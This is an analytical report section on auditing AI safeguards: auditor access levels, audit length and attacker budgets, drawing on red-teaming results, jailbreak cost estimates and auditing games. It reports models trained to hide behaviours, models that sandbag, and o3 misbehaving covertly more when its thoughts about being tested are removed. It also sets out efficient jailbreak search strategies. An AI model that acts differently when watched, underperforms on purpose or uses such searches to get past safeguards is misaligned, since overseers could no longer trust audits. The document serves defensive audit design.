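This is good evidence that deep access is practical and leads to repairs. It is weaker evidence of how much the access added, because no team with ordinary accounts worked alongside for comparison, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the weaknesses such a team would have found.

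### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned the long list of possible permissions into three access levels, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. They based the levels on published evaluation reports, earlier research, discussions with experts, and the standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
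|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries before release; versions from earlier in training; helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines; direct inspection of the filters |
| Information about safeguards | A list of safeguards; the design of filters and refusal rules; figures on how well they perform | Nothing further | The thresholds at which filters act; data used to train refusals, including attack prompts; rules on staff access |
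| Other information | System prompt and tools; intended behaviour; dangerous topics in the training data; statements about internal tests | How the provider ran its internal tests; settings used in deployment | Full internal reports and transcripts; detailed make-up of the training data; design of the software around the model |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
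| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a big jump in capabilities | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it gives fairly generous access for testing safeguards. An AL1 auditor can switch filters off, query a helpful-only model and read how the filters work, but can't see how the filters respond to particular requests until AL2. The paper was written mainly for people who measure dangerous capabilities, who often just want the filters turned off. For a robustness audit, it would make sense to provide the filters' responses at AL1.

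They think AL2 is clearly achievable for the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the British and American government institutes filter scores and details of safeguard design. AL3 was still experimental in January 2026, because no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The labels are also used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Under the latter's newer scheme, an auditor can have a helpful-only model with no filters, see all of its reasoning, and still count as having "black-box" access. Someone else might use "black-box audit" to mean one done with only a paid account, so the label alone could badly mislead a reader.

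### Why give auditors more than an attacker has?

Many researchers think auditors need more access than the attacker described in the robustness claim. If the claim is about members of the public with paid accounts, for example, the auditors would need more than paid accounts.

One reason is that secrets leak. Employees leave, documents get out, thieves may steal weights, and outsiders can learn a lot about a filter by probing it. If a safeguard works only because attackers don't know its design, it may fail soon after they learn it, and the earlier tests of MELON showed that such knowledge helps attackers. An audit that assumes secrecy can become outdated as soon as the design leaks, even if the model hasn't changed.

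Attackers also have more people and more time. A popular model may face thousands of hostile users for a year, while an audit might involve a few people for a few weeks. Auditors can't make as many attempts, but deep access lets them waste fewer.

Che and colleagues also argue from engineering practice. Engineers test safety-critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they expect, and they design buildings to carry several times the intended load. Similarly, an auditor could attack a model with methods that its users don't have. If the model withstands those attacks, it should also withstand the ones available to users.

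Let *b* be the highest success rate that any attacker with black-box access could reach on a given budget, and *w* the highest rate with white-box access on the same budget. A white-box attacker can ignore the extra access, so *w* is an upper bound on *b*. A low *w* would therefore guarantee a low *b*.

Auditors observe only *m*, the success rate of the white-box attacks they ran, and *m* ≤ *w*. If those attacks were poor, *m* could be lower than *b*, and a clever attacker with an ordinary account might succeed more often than the audit's worst-case estimate. Deep access therefore gives a useful upper bound only if the auditors use it to run strong attacks.

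Che and colleagues tested how well such a bound holds in practice. They applied eight methods meant to make Llama 3 8B, a small, openly available model, "unlearn" dangerous biology knowledge. This gave them 65 models, counting versions saved at different points in training. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself.

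On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The team also used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only team members affiliated with the institute could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could do, but it was not an upper bound on the five models where the unfamiliar attack recovered more.

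Tampering attacks could recover far more of the unlearned knowledge than prompt attacks. The original model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing scores about 0.25. Representation rerouting, the unlearning method with the best overall results, lowered the score to 0.26. The best prompt attack raised it to only 0.28, while the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. An auditor limited to prompt attacks would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

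Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks on nine models that other developers had trained for refusal or, in one case, to comply with everything. But nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack reliably predicts success with the other. All the models in the study came from the same small Llama model, and they acknowledge that prompts and tampering may defeat safeguards in different ways.

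### Do such attacks overstate the danger?

A provider could cite the same biology scores to argue against deep access. Customers of a closed service usually can't retrain the model. If the five prompt attacks fairly represent what those customers could do, the customers would recover almost nothing. Reporting 0.66 as the danger of the closed service would then be seriously misleading. For a model whose weights anyone can download, 0.66 would be the right figure to worry about.

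OpenAI says that a real attacker, unlike the UK institute's testers, would not see the monitors' reasoning or the details of the safeguards, and would face account bans. Towards the end of the project, finding a universal jailbreak against the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

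The objection is right about how auditors should word their results, but it is a poor reason to refuse them access. Auditors can look for a weakness while seeing the filters' decisions, then run the finished attack with only the access customers have. If the attack fails, they should report a weak component, not a break. If it works, they can report a break, because the extra access only helped them find the attack.

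That still leaves open how likely an outsider is to find the same attack. This likelihood matters less for a universal jailbreak than for most attacks, because one person can find it and publish it for everyone else. Flags raised by the inventor's attempts would not stop those people from using it, though the provider might notice the attack once they did. An audit report should therefore give the result on the customer version, along with the access, skill and number of flagged attempts needed to get it.

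The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked in roughly this way on ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released product. It found two new security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker, then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

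### Do auditors with more access find more?

The most direct comparisons come from auditing games, in which researchers plant a secret in a model and other people try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to weights and training data led to success, and the team limited to API access (queries through the provider's ordinary programming interface) failed.

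This game is a small experiment, although people often cite it in favour of deeper access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. That team had neither the weights nor the training data, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team played a game in which they tried to work out which of ten models were deliberately doing badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough there either. Several methods that use the models' internals later looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the game, when they already knew which models were underperforming on purpose. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game, and that ten models and one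 team are too few to give reliable detection rates.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested far more models, and their results were less favourable to white-box access. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model using either chat alone or chat plus one other tool, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

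With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. White-box tools helped on some of the easier models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on others. One white-box tool, which altered activations to try to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

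This counts against the idea that more access always helps, but the result needs caution. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to use good evidence when a tool produced it. A skilled researcher might have done much better with the same internals. The successful "black-box" tools also did things that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, such as writing the start of the target's answer or having it continue plain text with no chat format. Without the second model's help, these permissions gave no improvement over chat (34.5% to 35.0%), so the agent needed both the permissions and a good way to exploit them.

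Evaluators also want white-box access because models may behave better when they suspect a test, as Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI. Apollo and OpenAI tested this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. When they removed the model's thoughts about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

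Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it recognised tests, the model mentioned a test in its written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, while methods that read its activations found unspoken signs at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and models with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to reduce a model's internal sense of being tested, if the provider can do so itself.

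Apollo is an evaluator, so it would benefit from these changes, and its argument concerns models that deceive people. The same problem could produce a false pass in a robustness audit if a model refused more readily when it suspected an audit, but Apollo offers no evidence that this happens with jailbreaks. Its proposal for equal access applies better to robustness audits. Outside evaluators would get the same kinds of access as the provider's own testers unless the provider could show that the evaluators didn't need it. A provider whose red team sees filter scores would then have to justify hiding them from the auditors.

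### Can data and computing power replace access?

Goyal and colleagues studied this question directly in November 2026 by varying access, data and compute together. A small neural network, called a probe, stood in for the auditor. They gave it a set amount of information about a model, trained it on cases where they knew the right answer, and scored it on new cases. They repeated this with every combination of these resources.

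*P*(*a*, *n*, *p*) is the best score an auditor can get with access level *a*, *n* queries and a probe with *p* parameters. Combinations with the same score lie on a level curve. If a curve links a combination with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, more queries can replace access at that score. If no number of queries brings the low-access probe up to the required score, queries can't replace access.

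The researchers need full access and known answers to draw these curves, so an auditor couldn't draw them during a real audit. The curves are meant to provide evidence for setting audit rules. The scores are lower bounds, since somebody might design a better probe that uses the same resources.

| Task for the probe | Models | Effect of each resource |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and compute mattered most; more access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
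| Detect whether a developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access mattered most; with only yes-or-no predictions, the probe was guessing |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output mattered most; data also helped |

The first two tasks show why there can't be a single exchange rate between queries and access. The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average output for one group and its average for the other. The auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and more outputs give a better estimate. With larger probes, increasing the number of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. In the manipulation task, the developer chooses a false response that looks plausible, so the auditor can't tell from a bare "yes" which input produced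 it, no matter how many such answers they collect.

Lie detection is the closest of the three to an audit of a chatbot. It is scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers (the stages of computation inside the model), the probe averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, it averaged 0.92, so seeing one layer slightly more than made up for having a thirtieth of the data. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98.

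Access to the layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. If these results held more widely, a provider could give auditors most of the benefit while exposing only a small part of the model.

However, the results behind these averages varied widely between models. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma when it used only the reply text. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. More data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers on Mistral, but not on the other models. An access rule based on Gemma might give an auditor of Mistral far too little access.

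The probes also did much worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues trained them on cases where an instruction told the model to deceive, then tested them on other cases, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral were close to guessing. More data often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes learned peculiarities of the lies in their training data.

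Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can sometimes replace one another. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable, but allow that deeper model access or better information could partly make up for a short deadline. The two papers are closer than these statements suggest, because Goyal and colleagues also found limits to substitution. In their results, data could replace access when the outputs already contained the answer, partly replaced it in lie detection, and could not replace it when the probe had only yes-or-no predictions.

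### What a robustness version would measure

None of the three tasks tests jailbreak resistance. A probe sorts or measures previously collected cases; it doesn't generate attacks or revise them after a refusal. "Compute" in the study means the size of the probe, whereas an auditor attacking a chatbot would use computing power to generate and test attempts. Goyal and colleagues suggest that others could extend their method to adaptive queries and audit length, and a robustness study would need both.

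Such a study could start with a collection of protected models that have known weaknesses. The same automated attacker, and human teams of similar skill, would attack these models with different levels of access. Some attackers would see only the models' answers. Others would also get the filters' decisions, the ability to switch the filters off, a helpful-only model, the design documents, or activations and gradients. Within each group, the researchers would vary the number of queries, the computing power and the hours of skilled work.

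The score would be the share of known weaknesses for which the attackers found a jailbreak that worked on the customer version of the system. Attacks that work only with the filters off would not count. One minus the score would be the share of these weaknesses that such an audit misses, which readers need to know to judge the risk of a false pass.

The level curves would then show how many extra queries make up for less access. Suppose attackers who could see filter decisions found 80% of the weaknesses with 10,000 queries, and attackers who couldn't see them needed 50,000. A provider that wanted to hide the decisions could offer five times as many queries instead. If the second group never reached 80%, no number of extra queries would make up for hiding the decisions.

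The hardest part would be knowing the right answers. Goyal and colleagues could calculate each classifier's fairness gap, but nobody has a complete list of the jailbreaks that work on a real chatbot. Researchers could plant weaknesses, as Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours, though planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They could instead pool every jailbreak that any team found and score each team against the pool, but this would leave out any jailbreak that all the teams missed. They should also include kinds of safeguard that the attackers hadn't practised on, because the lie detectors performed badly on unfamiliar lies.

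Without such a study, nobody knows how many extra queries or weeks would make up for hidden filter decisions. The case for switchable filters, a helpful-only model and visible filter decisions rests on the reasoning about separate parts and on OpenAI's experience with the UK institute. That seems enough to make all three standard in a serious audit of safeguards, particularly as companies have already provided them. The evidence for full white-box access is strongest when the claim being audited covers stolen weights, open weights or customers who can fine-tune the model. For a closed service, white-box access could still expose weaknesses that prompts miss, but auditors would need the skill and time to use it and would have to check that their attacks work on the version customers use.

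## How long must the audit last, and how large must the attackers' budget be?

Auditors with good access waste fewer attempts, but they still need time and resources. Their attacker budget consists of people, skill, hours, queries, computing power and money.

If a report gives only one of the six, the reader has to guess the rest. "A million queries" might mean that a skilled team spent a month steering an automated search, or that someone left a script running over a weekend. "Three weeks" might mean four specialists working full time, or one who was also working on two other audits.

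### How one limit sets another

Suppose an auditor runs the automated text attack GCG, which needs 256,000 queries for each goal, on a service that accepts 60 requests a minute. One goal takes 256,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 4,267 minutes, or about 71 hours. Twenty goals take 59 days of continuous running. A provider could therefore grant four weeks of access, but an ordinary rate limit like this one would leave time for only nine goals.

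Raising the limit to 600 requests a minute would cut the time for the twenty goals to about six days. Raising it further eventually stops helping, because each round uses the results of the previous one. If the model takes a minute to answer, GCG's 500 rounds take more than eight hours even if the auditor can send all 512 queries in a round at once.

The attackers may run out of money before they run out of time. At an assumed one cent per query, the search costs $2,560 for one goal and $51,200 for twenty.

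People can't make nearly this many attempts. The seven experts who attacked Zhang and colleagues' text-to-picture defence submitted about 20 strategies an hour, at roughly $7 each. At that pace, 256,000 attempts would keep one person busy for more than six years, so experts have to choose their attempts carefully. Expert hours also limit how useful an automated search can be. If a search produces 600 apparent successes and a chemist needs ten minutes to check each one, the checking takes 100 hours.

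### How long auditors have had

The table combines figures from Charnock and colleagues, SC Media and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Who tested it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI's own and outside red-teamers | About 5,000 hours in total |
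| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Four private red-teaming organisations | More than a month, from 3 June |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Several rounds, with fixes in between |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Charnock and colleagues write about evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so the Claude figures measure how long outsiders had access to the model. They may have spent only part of that time attacking its safeguards. The GPT-5 figure counts working hours and includes OpenAI's own staff. At 40 hours a week, 5,000 hours is five weeks of work for 25 people.

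The private testers of GPT-5.6 had about five weeks before OpenAI published the system card on 9 July, longer than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But they had less time with the system that customers received, because OpenAI kept changing its policies and safeguards in response to their findings, and it fixed everything they had found before launch. Some parts of the final system may have had only a few days of outside testing.

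On the other hand, OpenAI has worked with the testers over many launches, and they already knew its safeguards and categories of forbidden content. They could probably do in five weeks what would take a newcomer much longer. This makes experienced auditors valuable, but it also makes it harder for new auditors to compete with them or check their work.

### One week, four weeks and four months

The table shows what a team of four, each working 40 hours a week, could do in audits of different lengths. The third column assumes that the same 71-hour search runs without a break. Charnock and colleagues' discussion of short and long evaluations supports most of the description of the work in the first two rows, but the four-month row is an extrapolation.

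| Length | Skilled hours | Complete searches | Work that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 160 | 2 | Known attacks, existing tools, and human attempts at the most obvious weaknesses |
| Four weeks | 640 | 9 | New attacks designed for this system, repeat runs, expert checks of the answers, and perhaps one retest after fixes |
| Four months | About 2,700 | 40 | Building an automated attacker for this provider's safeguards, covering several domains and languages, and retesting after several rounds of fixes |

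According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. They can therefore find obvious vulnerabilities but can't be very confident in the overall result. With 20 business days or more, they can write tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat them often enough to get reliable statistics.

These boundaries come from published practice and expert judgement, and no experiment has varied the length of an audit while keeping everything else the same. The boundaries also assume a constant number of staff. A provider that doubles the length of an audit but halves the staff adds no working hours, although the auditors have longer to think and to wait for slow searches to finish.

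A longer audit also requires more support from the provider's staff, may delay the release, and gives the model more time to change, perhaps so much that the findings no longer apply to it. Auditors could start on an earlier version and spend the last week repeating their best attacks on the final one. That would show which old attacks still work, but would leave little time to find weaknesses that the latest changes introduced.

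Four weeks looks like a reasonable minimum for auditing a well-defended model. A week is enough for a minor update if the same team recently audited the previous version, or for a model that fails on the first day. Four months is easier to justify when the claim being audited covers several kinds of weapon or the auditors have to build their own tools.

### How success grows with the budget

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measured how much extra attempts help an attacker. It used 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker reads the defender's reply after each attempt and can change its approach, while the defender has no memory of earlier attempts. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker was allowed 15 attempts.

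Repetition alone could explain much of that increase. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 15 attempts would produce at least one success about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). The result is therefore stronger evidence for allowing many attempts than for the value of revising them. Other experiments have shown the value of revision more directly.

The benchmark results also give a reason to spread the budget across scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well overall, with attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded against Opus 60% of the time and against GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. The sample was small, so the true rate for Opus could be anywhere from 36% to 80%, but even 36% would be a serious weakness. An auditor who had spent the whole budget on other scenarios would have missed it.

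Using different attackers also helps. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. But three attackers cost more than one, so this result doesn't show that an auditor should always add a second attacker before giving the first one more attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures effort by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first system, but more than seven hours on the second, where they had to invent a new attack. The new attack took about 40 times as long and worked about as well as the old one.

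*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. It also reports that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. An audit budget that is generous for one domain or provider could therefore be far too small for another.

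By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The newest figures, from July 2026, are less precise. OpenAI says AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. These jailbreaks also worked on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. These times can't be added to the earlier trend, which rose from ten minutes to seven hours, because the earlier tests concerned biology.

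Davies rightly calls time-to-break a rough metric. It depends on which expert did the work, what they had learned from earlier models, and whether they got lucky. Attackers also improve, so a model that takes seven hours to break this year and three hours next year may not have changed.

Even with these problems, hours are easier to interpret than a refusal rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the older GPT-5.6 models. If a real attacker's attempts succeeded at the same rates, and independently of one another, the average number of attempts needed would rise only from about 2.4 to 12. A program can make the extra attempts in minutes. The attacker would still have to get past the filters around the model, which could take far more effort.

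The audit needs four weeks, even though an expert needed only seven hours, because those seven hours covered finding one jailbreak in one domain. The expert also worked at an institute that attacks these systems all year. The figure doesn't include arranging access, testing other domains, checking the answers or trying again after a fix. Auditors who find a break on the first day can refute a robustness claim early, but if they find none, they need the rest of the budget for the result to be informative.

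### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* measures attack effort in money. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidates, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 by experts. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

The random candidates produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They produced none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

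An average over dozens of jailbreaks isn't quite what an attacker cares about, because one is enough. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first. Its imagined attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and tests the rest on 103. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *r*

Here *c* is the average price of a query and *s* is the share of candidates that pass the first test, so the square bracket gives the average number of queries per candidate. *N* is the number of candidates and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *N* ÷ *W* is the average number of candidates the attacker must try for each one that passes both. The last factor, *r*, is at least 1 and corrects for successful candidates that are near copies of one another.

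In an invented example, a query costs five cents, 10% of candidates pass the first test, 20 in 1,000 candidates are good, and *r* = 1.5. The attacker uses 17.5 queries per candidate and goes through 50 candidates, which costs about $66 after the correction. Skipping the first test and using 103 queries on every candidate would cost about $386.

FAR.AI's real estimates show a similar gap. The first universal jailbreak for chemical weapons requests cost $102 on Grok 4.5 with the quick first test and $719 without it. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost $307 with the test and about $3,300 without it. For each model, the techniques were the same and only how sensibly the attacker spent the money differed. An auditor with a poor search plan could therefore use up a sizable budget and learn little.

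Skill reduces the required budget even more. For Grok 4.5, 385 of the experts' 500 candidates (77%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. An attacker choosing at random would have to try about 56 candidates on average to find one that works on Gemini, while one using the experts' candidates would need two or three. The experts mostly exploited the same weak domains that the random search had exposed, so random search seems adequate for ranking these models but greatly overstates the budget a skilled attacker would need.

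The dollar figures exclude the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has it. For anyone who doesn't, it presents the costs as a comparison between models.

FAR.AI gives a cost of more than $14,200 wherever it found no universal jailbreak. The figure is the same for every domain on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on the other two models, because it depends on how much FAR.AI tested, so a larger unsuccessful search would have produced a higher figure for the same model.

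The biology figure needs particular caution because FAR.AI's automatic grader missed a third of the biology answers that human reviewers counted as successful. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The threshold could still be reached, since ten candidates passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but some universal jailbreaks for biology may have gone uncounted.

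Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that such a cost can be a poor guide to what another kind of attacker would need to spend. FAR.AI ran fixed attacks and found nothing, while AISI's experts revised theirs and often succeeded within hours. A full working day would cost about $1,100 at the rate for Zhang and colleagues' experts, roughly $140 an hour. AISI had help that outsiders lack, including access to the monitoring model's reasoning and the filters' live decisions. FAR.AI also tested in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks AISI had reported. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so those fixes probably don't explain the whole difference.

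Computing power doesn't reliably replace skill either. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours (measured in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. With the best jailbreak this search found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards on, compared with 83% when nothing blocked it. After further fixes, it solved none with that jailbreak. AISI's human testers still found universal jailbreaks that worked on long cybersecurity tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used its search to repair the system and AISI may have attacked the repaired version. Even so, a huge computing budget doesn't prove that an attack was strong.

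### Should the budget have a ceiling?

Nasr and colleagues think researchers shouldn't impose an artificial limit when they test a defence, because the aim is to find out whether it works at all, which is a separate question from how hard it is to break. In cryptography, designers assume that the attacker knows the system and has enormous computing power. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine trying a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years to try them all. A defence that a group of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no comparable security, and Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should describe it as if it did.

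This protects readers from the common trick of giving the attacker a small budget and reporting the attack's failure as robustness. It also avoids guessing what attackers can afford, which changes as computing gets cheaper and better tools spread.

However, no audit can have an unlimited budget. Even Nasr and colleagues capped their search at 800 queries per scenario when they compared it with people. An unlimited attacker would probably also break every chatbot now on sale. If an audit reported only that they all failed, readers couldn't tell the system that took ten minutes to break from the one that took seven hours.

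The alternative is to match the budget to a stated threat. OpenAI expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. Delay can protect people even if the safeguard eventually fails, because it gives the provider longer to spot the attacker and ban the account. AISI also argues that the cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually become cheap and widely available. Strong safeguards on today's best models can postpone that moment and give governments and defenders time to prepare, a period AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

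Matching the audit's budget to the expected attacker has a weakness when the threat is a universal jailbreak, because other people can easily copy it. An audit budgeted for a lone amateur with a free weekend may correctly find that this person would fail, yet miss a jailbreak that the amateur could download a month later. The budget should therefore match the most capable person likely to find and share an attack, even when the people who would misuse it have little skill.

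Public attackers can also, together, spend more time on a model than its testers did. OpenAI's testers spent roughly 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, and 2,000 people would exceed that by spending three hours each. SC Media reports that within a day of the model's release, at least three groups claimed they had got it to give instructions for making explosives. These were the groups' own claims, and the earlier testing may have concentrated on other dangers. FAR.AI also points out that a malicious user whom one model refuses can try another, so even if one service is hard to jailbreak, that may not delay the person much.

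For a published verdict, a matched budget with a generous margin is more useful than a promise of unlimited effort. Before testing starts, the auditors should justify their choice of attacker, so that nobody can weaken the attacker afterwards to fit the result. They should keep testing after the first break if they have time, and report how much of each resource each break needed. A provider whose system breaks after ten minutes and one whose system breaks after forty hours both fail an unlimited test, but customers have good reason to treat them differently. Researchers proposing a new kind of defence should still follow Nasr and colleagues' advice, because they usually claim that the method itself works.

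### Scoring the attacker

Product security has used matched attackers for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, evaluators add up points for everything an attack requires. The 2022 edition of the standard's evaluation methodology uses these values:

| What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day, 0; a week, 1; two weeks, 2; one month, 4; two months, 7; three months, 10; four months, 13; five months, 15; six months, 17; longer, 19 |
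| Expertise | Layman, 0; proficient, 3; expert, 6; experts in several fields, 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, 0; restricted, 3; sensitive, 7; critical, 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, 0; easy, 1; moderate, 4; difficult, 10 |
| Equipment | Standard, 0; specialised, 4; bespoke, 7; several bespoke kinds, 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker with "basic" potential could carry out the attack. The next levels are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19) and "high" (20 to 24). An attack that scores 25 or more is beyond even a high-potential attacker.

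Suppose one expert finds a universal jailbreak in one working day, using public knowledge and an ordinary computer. The attack scores 6 points for expertise, none for time, knowledge or equipment, and 0 or perhaps 1 for the opportunity to attack a public chatbot. The total of 6 or 7 is in the basic range, so a product with this weakness would fail at every level of the standard's vulnerability tests.

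AISI's seven-hour jailbreak would get about the same score if its expert used only public knowledge. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours earns no points for time on this scale, because both fit into a day. The safeguards still improved, since the first attack needed only a trick that anyone could look up, while the second needed an expert to invent one. An attack by a single expert with public knowledge, ordinary equipment and unlimited opportunity would have to take more than six months to score 25.

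AISI's work on GPT-5.6 is harder to score because the experts worked quickly but could see exact policy wording and live filter decisions. An expert's attack within a day would score 9, still basic, if an evaluator treated that information as restricted, or 13, enhanced-basic, if the evaluator treated it as sensitive. If an outsider could find the same jailbreak without that information, the attack would lose the knowledge points but might gain points for taking longer.

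The scale wasn't designed for chatbots. It has no separate entry for queries, and it would have to count a large rented computing cluster as equipment, probably specialised. It also scores an attack only once, although the attack's difficulty can drop suddenly. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a layman can use it within minutes, and the score falls close to zero until the provider blocks it. AI auditors could still use the scale's method of scoring each resource separately, with thresholds that everyone knows in advance. They would need finer steps for time, because most of the differences between today's models appear within the first day.

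### Twelve weeks for a bank

Banks' security tests are also much longer than most audits of AI models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial institutions chosen by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. Specialists first work out who is likely to attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems, while only a few of its staff know about the test. The European Commission's 2025 technical rules require the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks. That is more than twice as long as the private testers had with GPT-5.6 before its release, and twelve times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.

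The 12-week figure doesn't apply directly to testing a chatbot. Bank testers may have to get into a network, move through it slowly and avoid alarms, whereas a jailbreaker can start with a paid account and get an answer in seconds. An audit of a company's whole AI service, including account bans and the staff who investigate suspicious users, would be closer to a bank test. Testing whether those staff notice a patient attacker could easily take months.

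The bank rules also cover testers who run short of time. If they get stuck and have no reasonable alternative, the bank's small control team may give them a "leg-up", such as information or access that lets them continue from the next stage. AI auditors who have spent two weeks failing to get past an input filter could likewise ask the provider to switch it off, then spend the remaining two weeks on the model and the output filter. The final report would have to state which stage the auditors skipped and how long they had tried to get through it.

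## What does it prove when the attackers find no way through?

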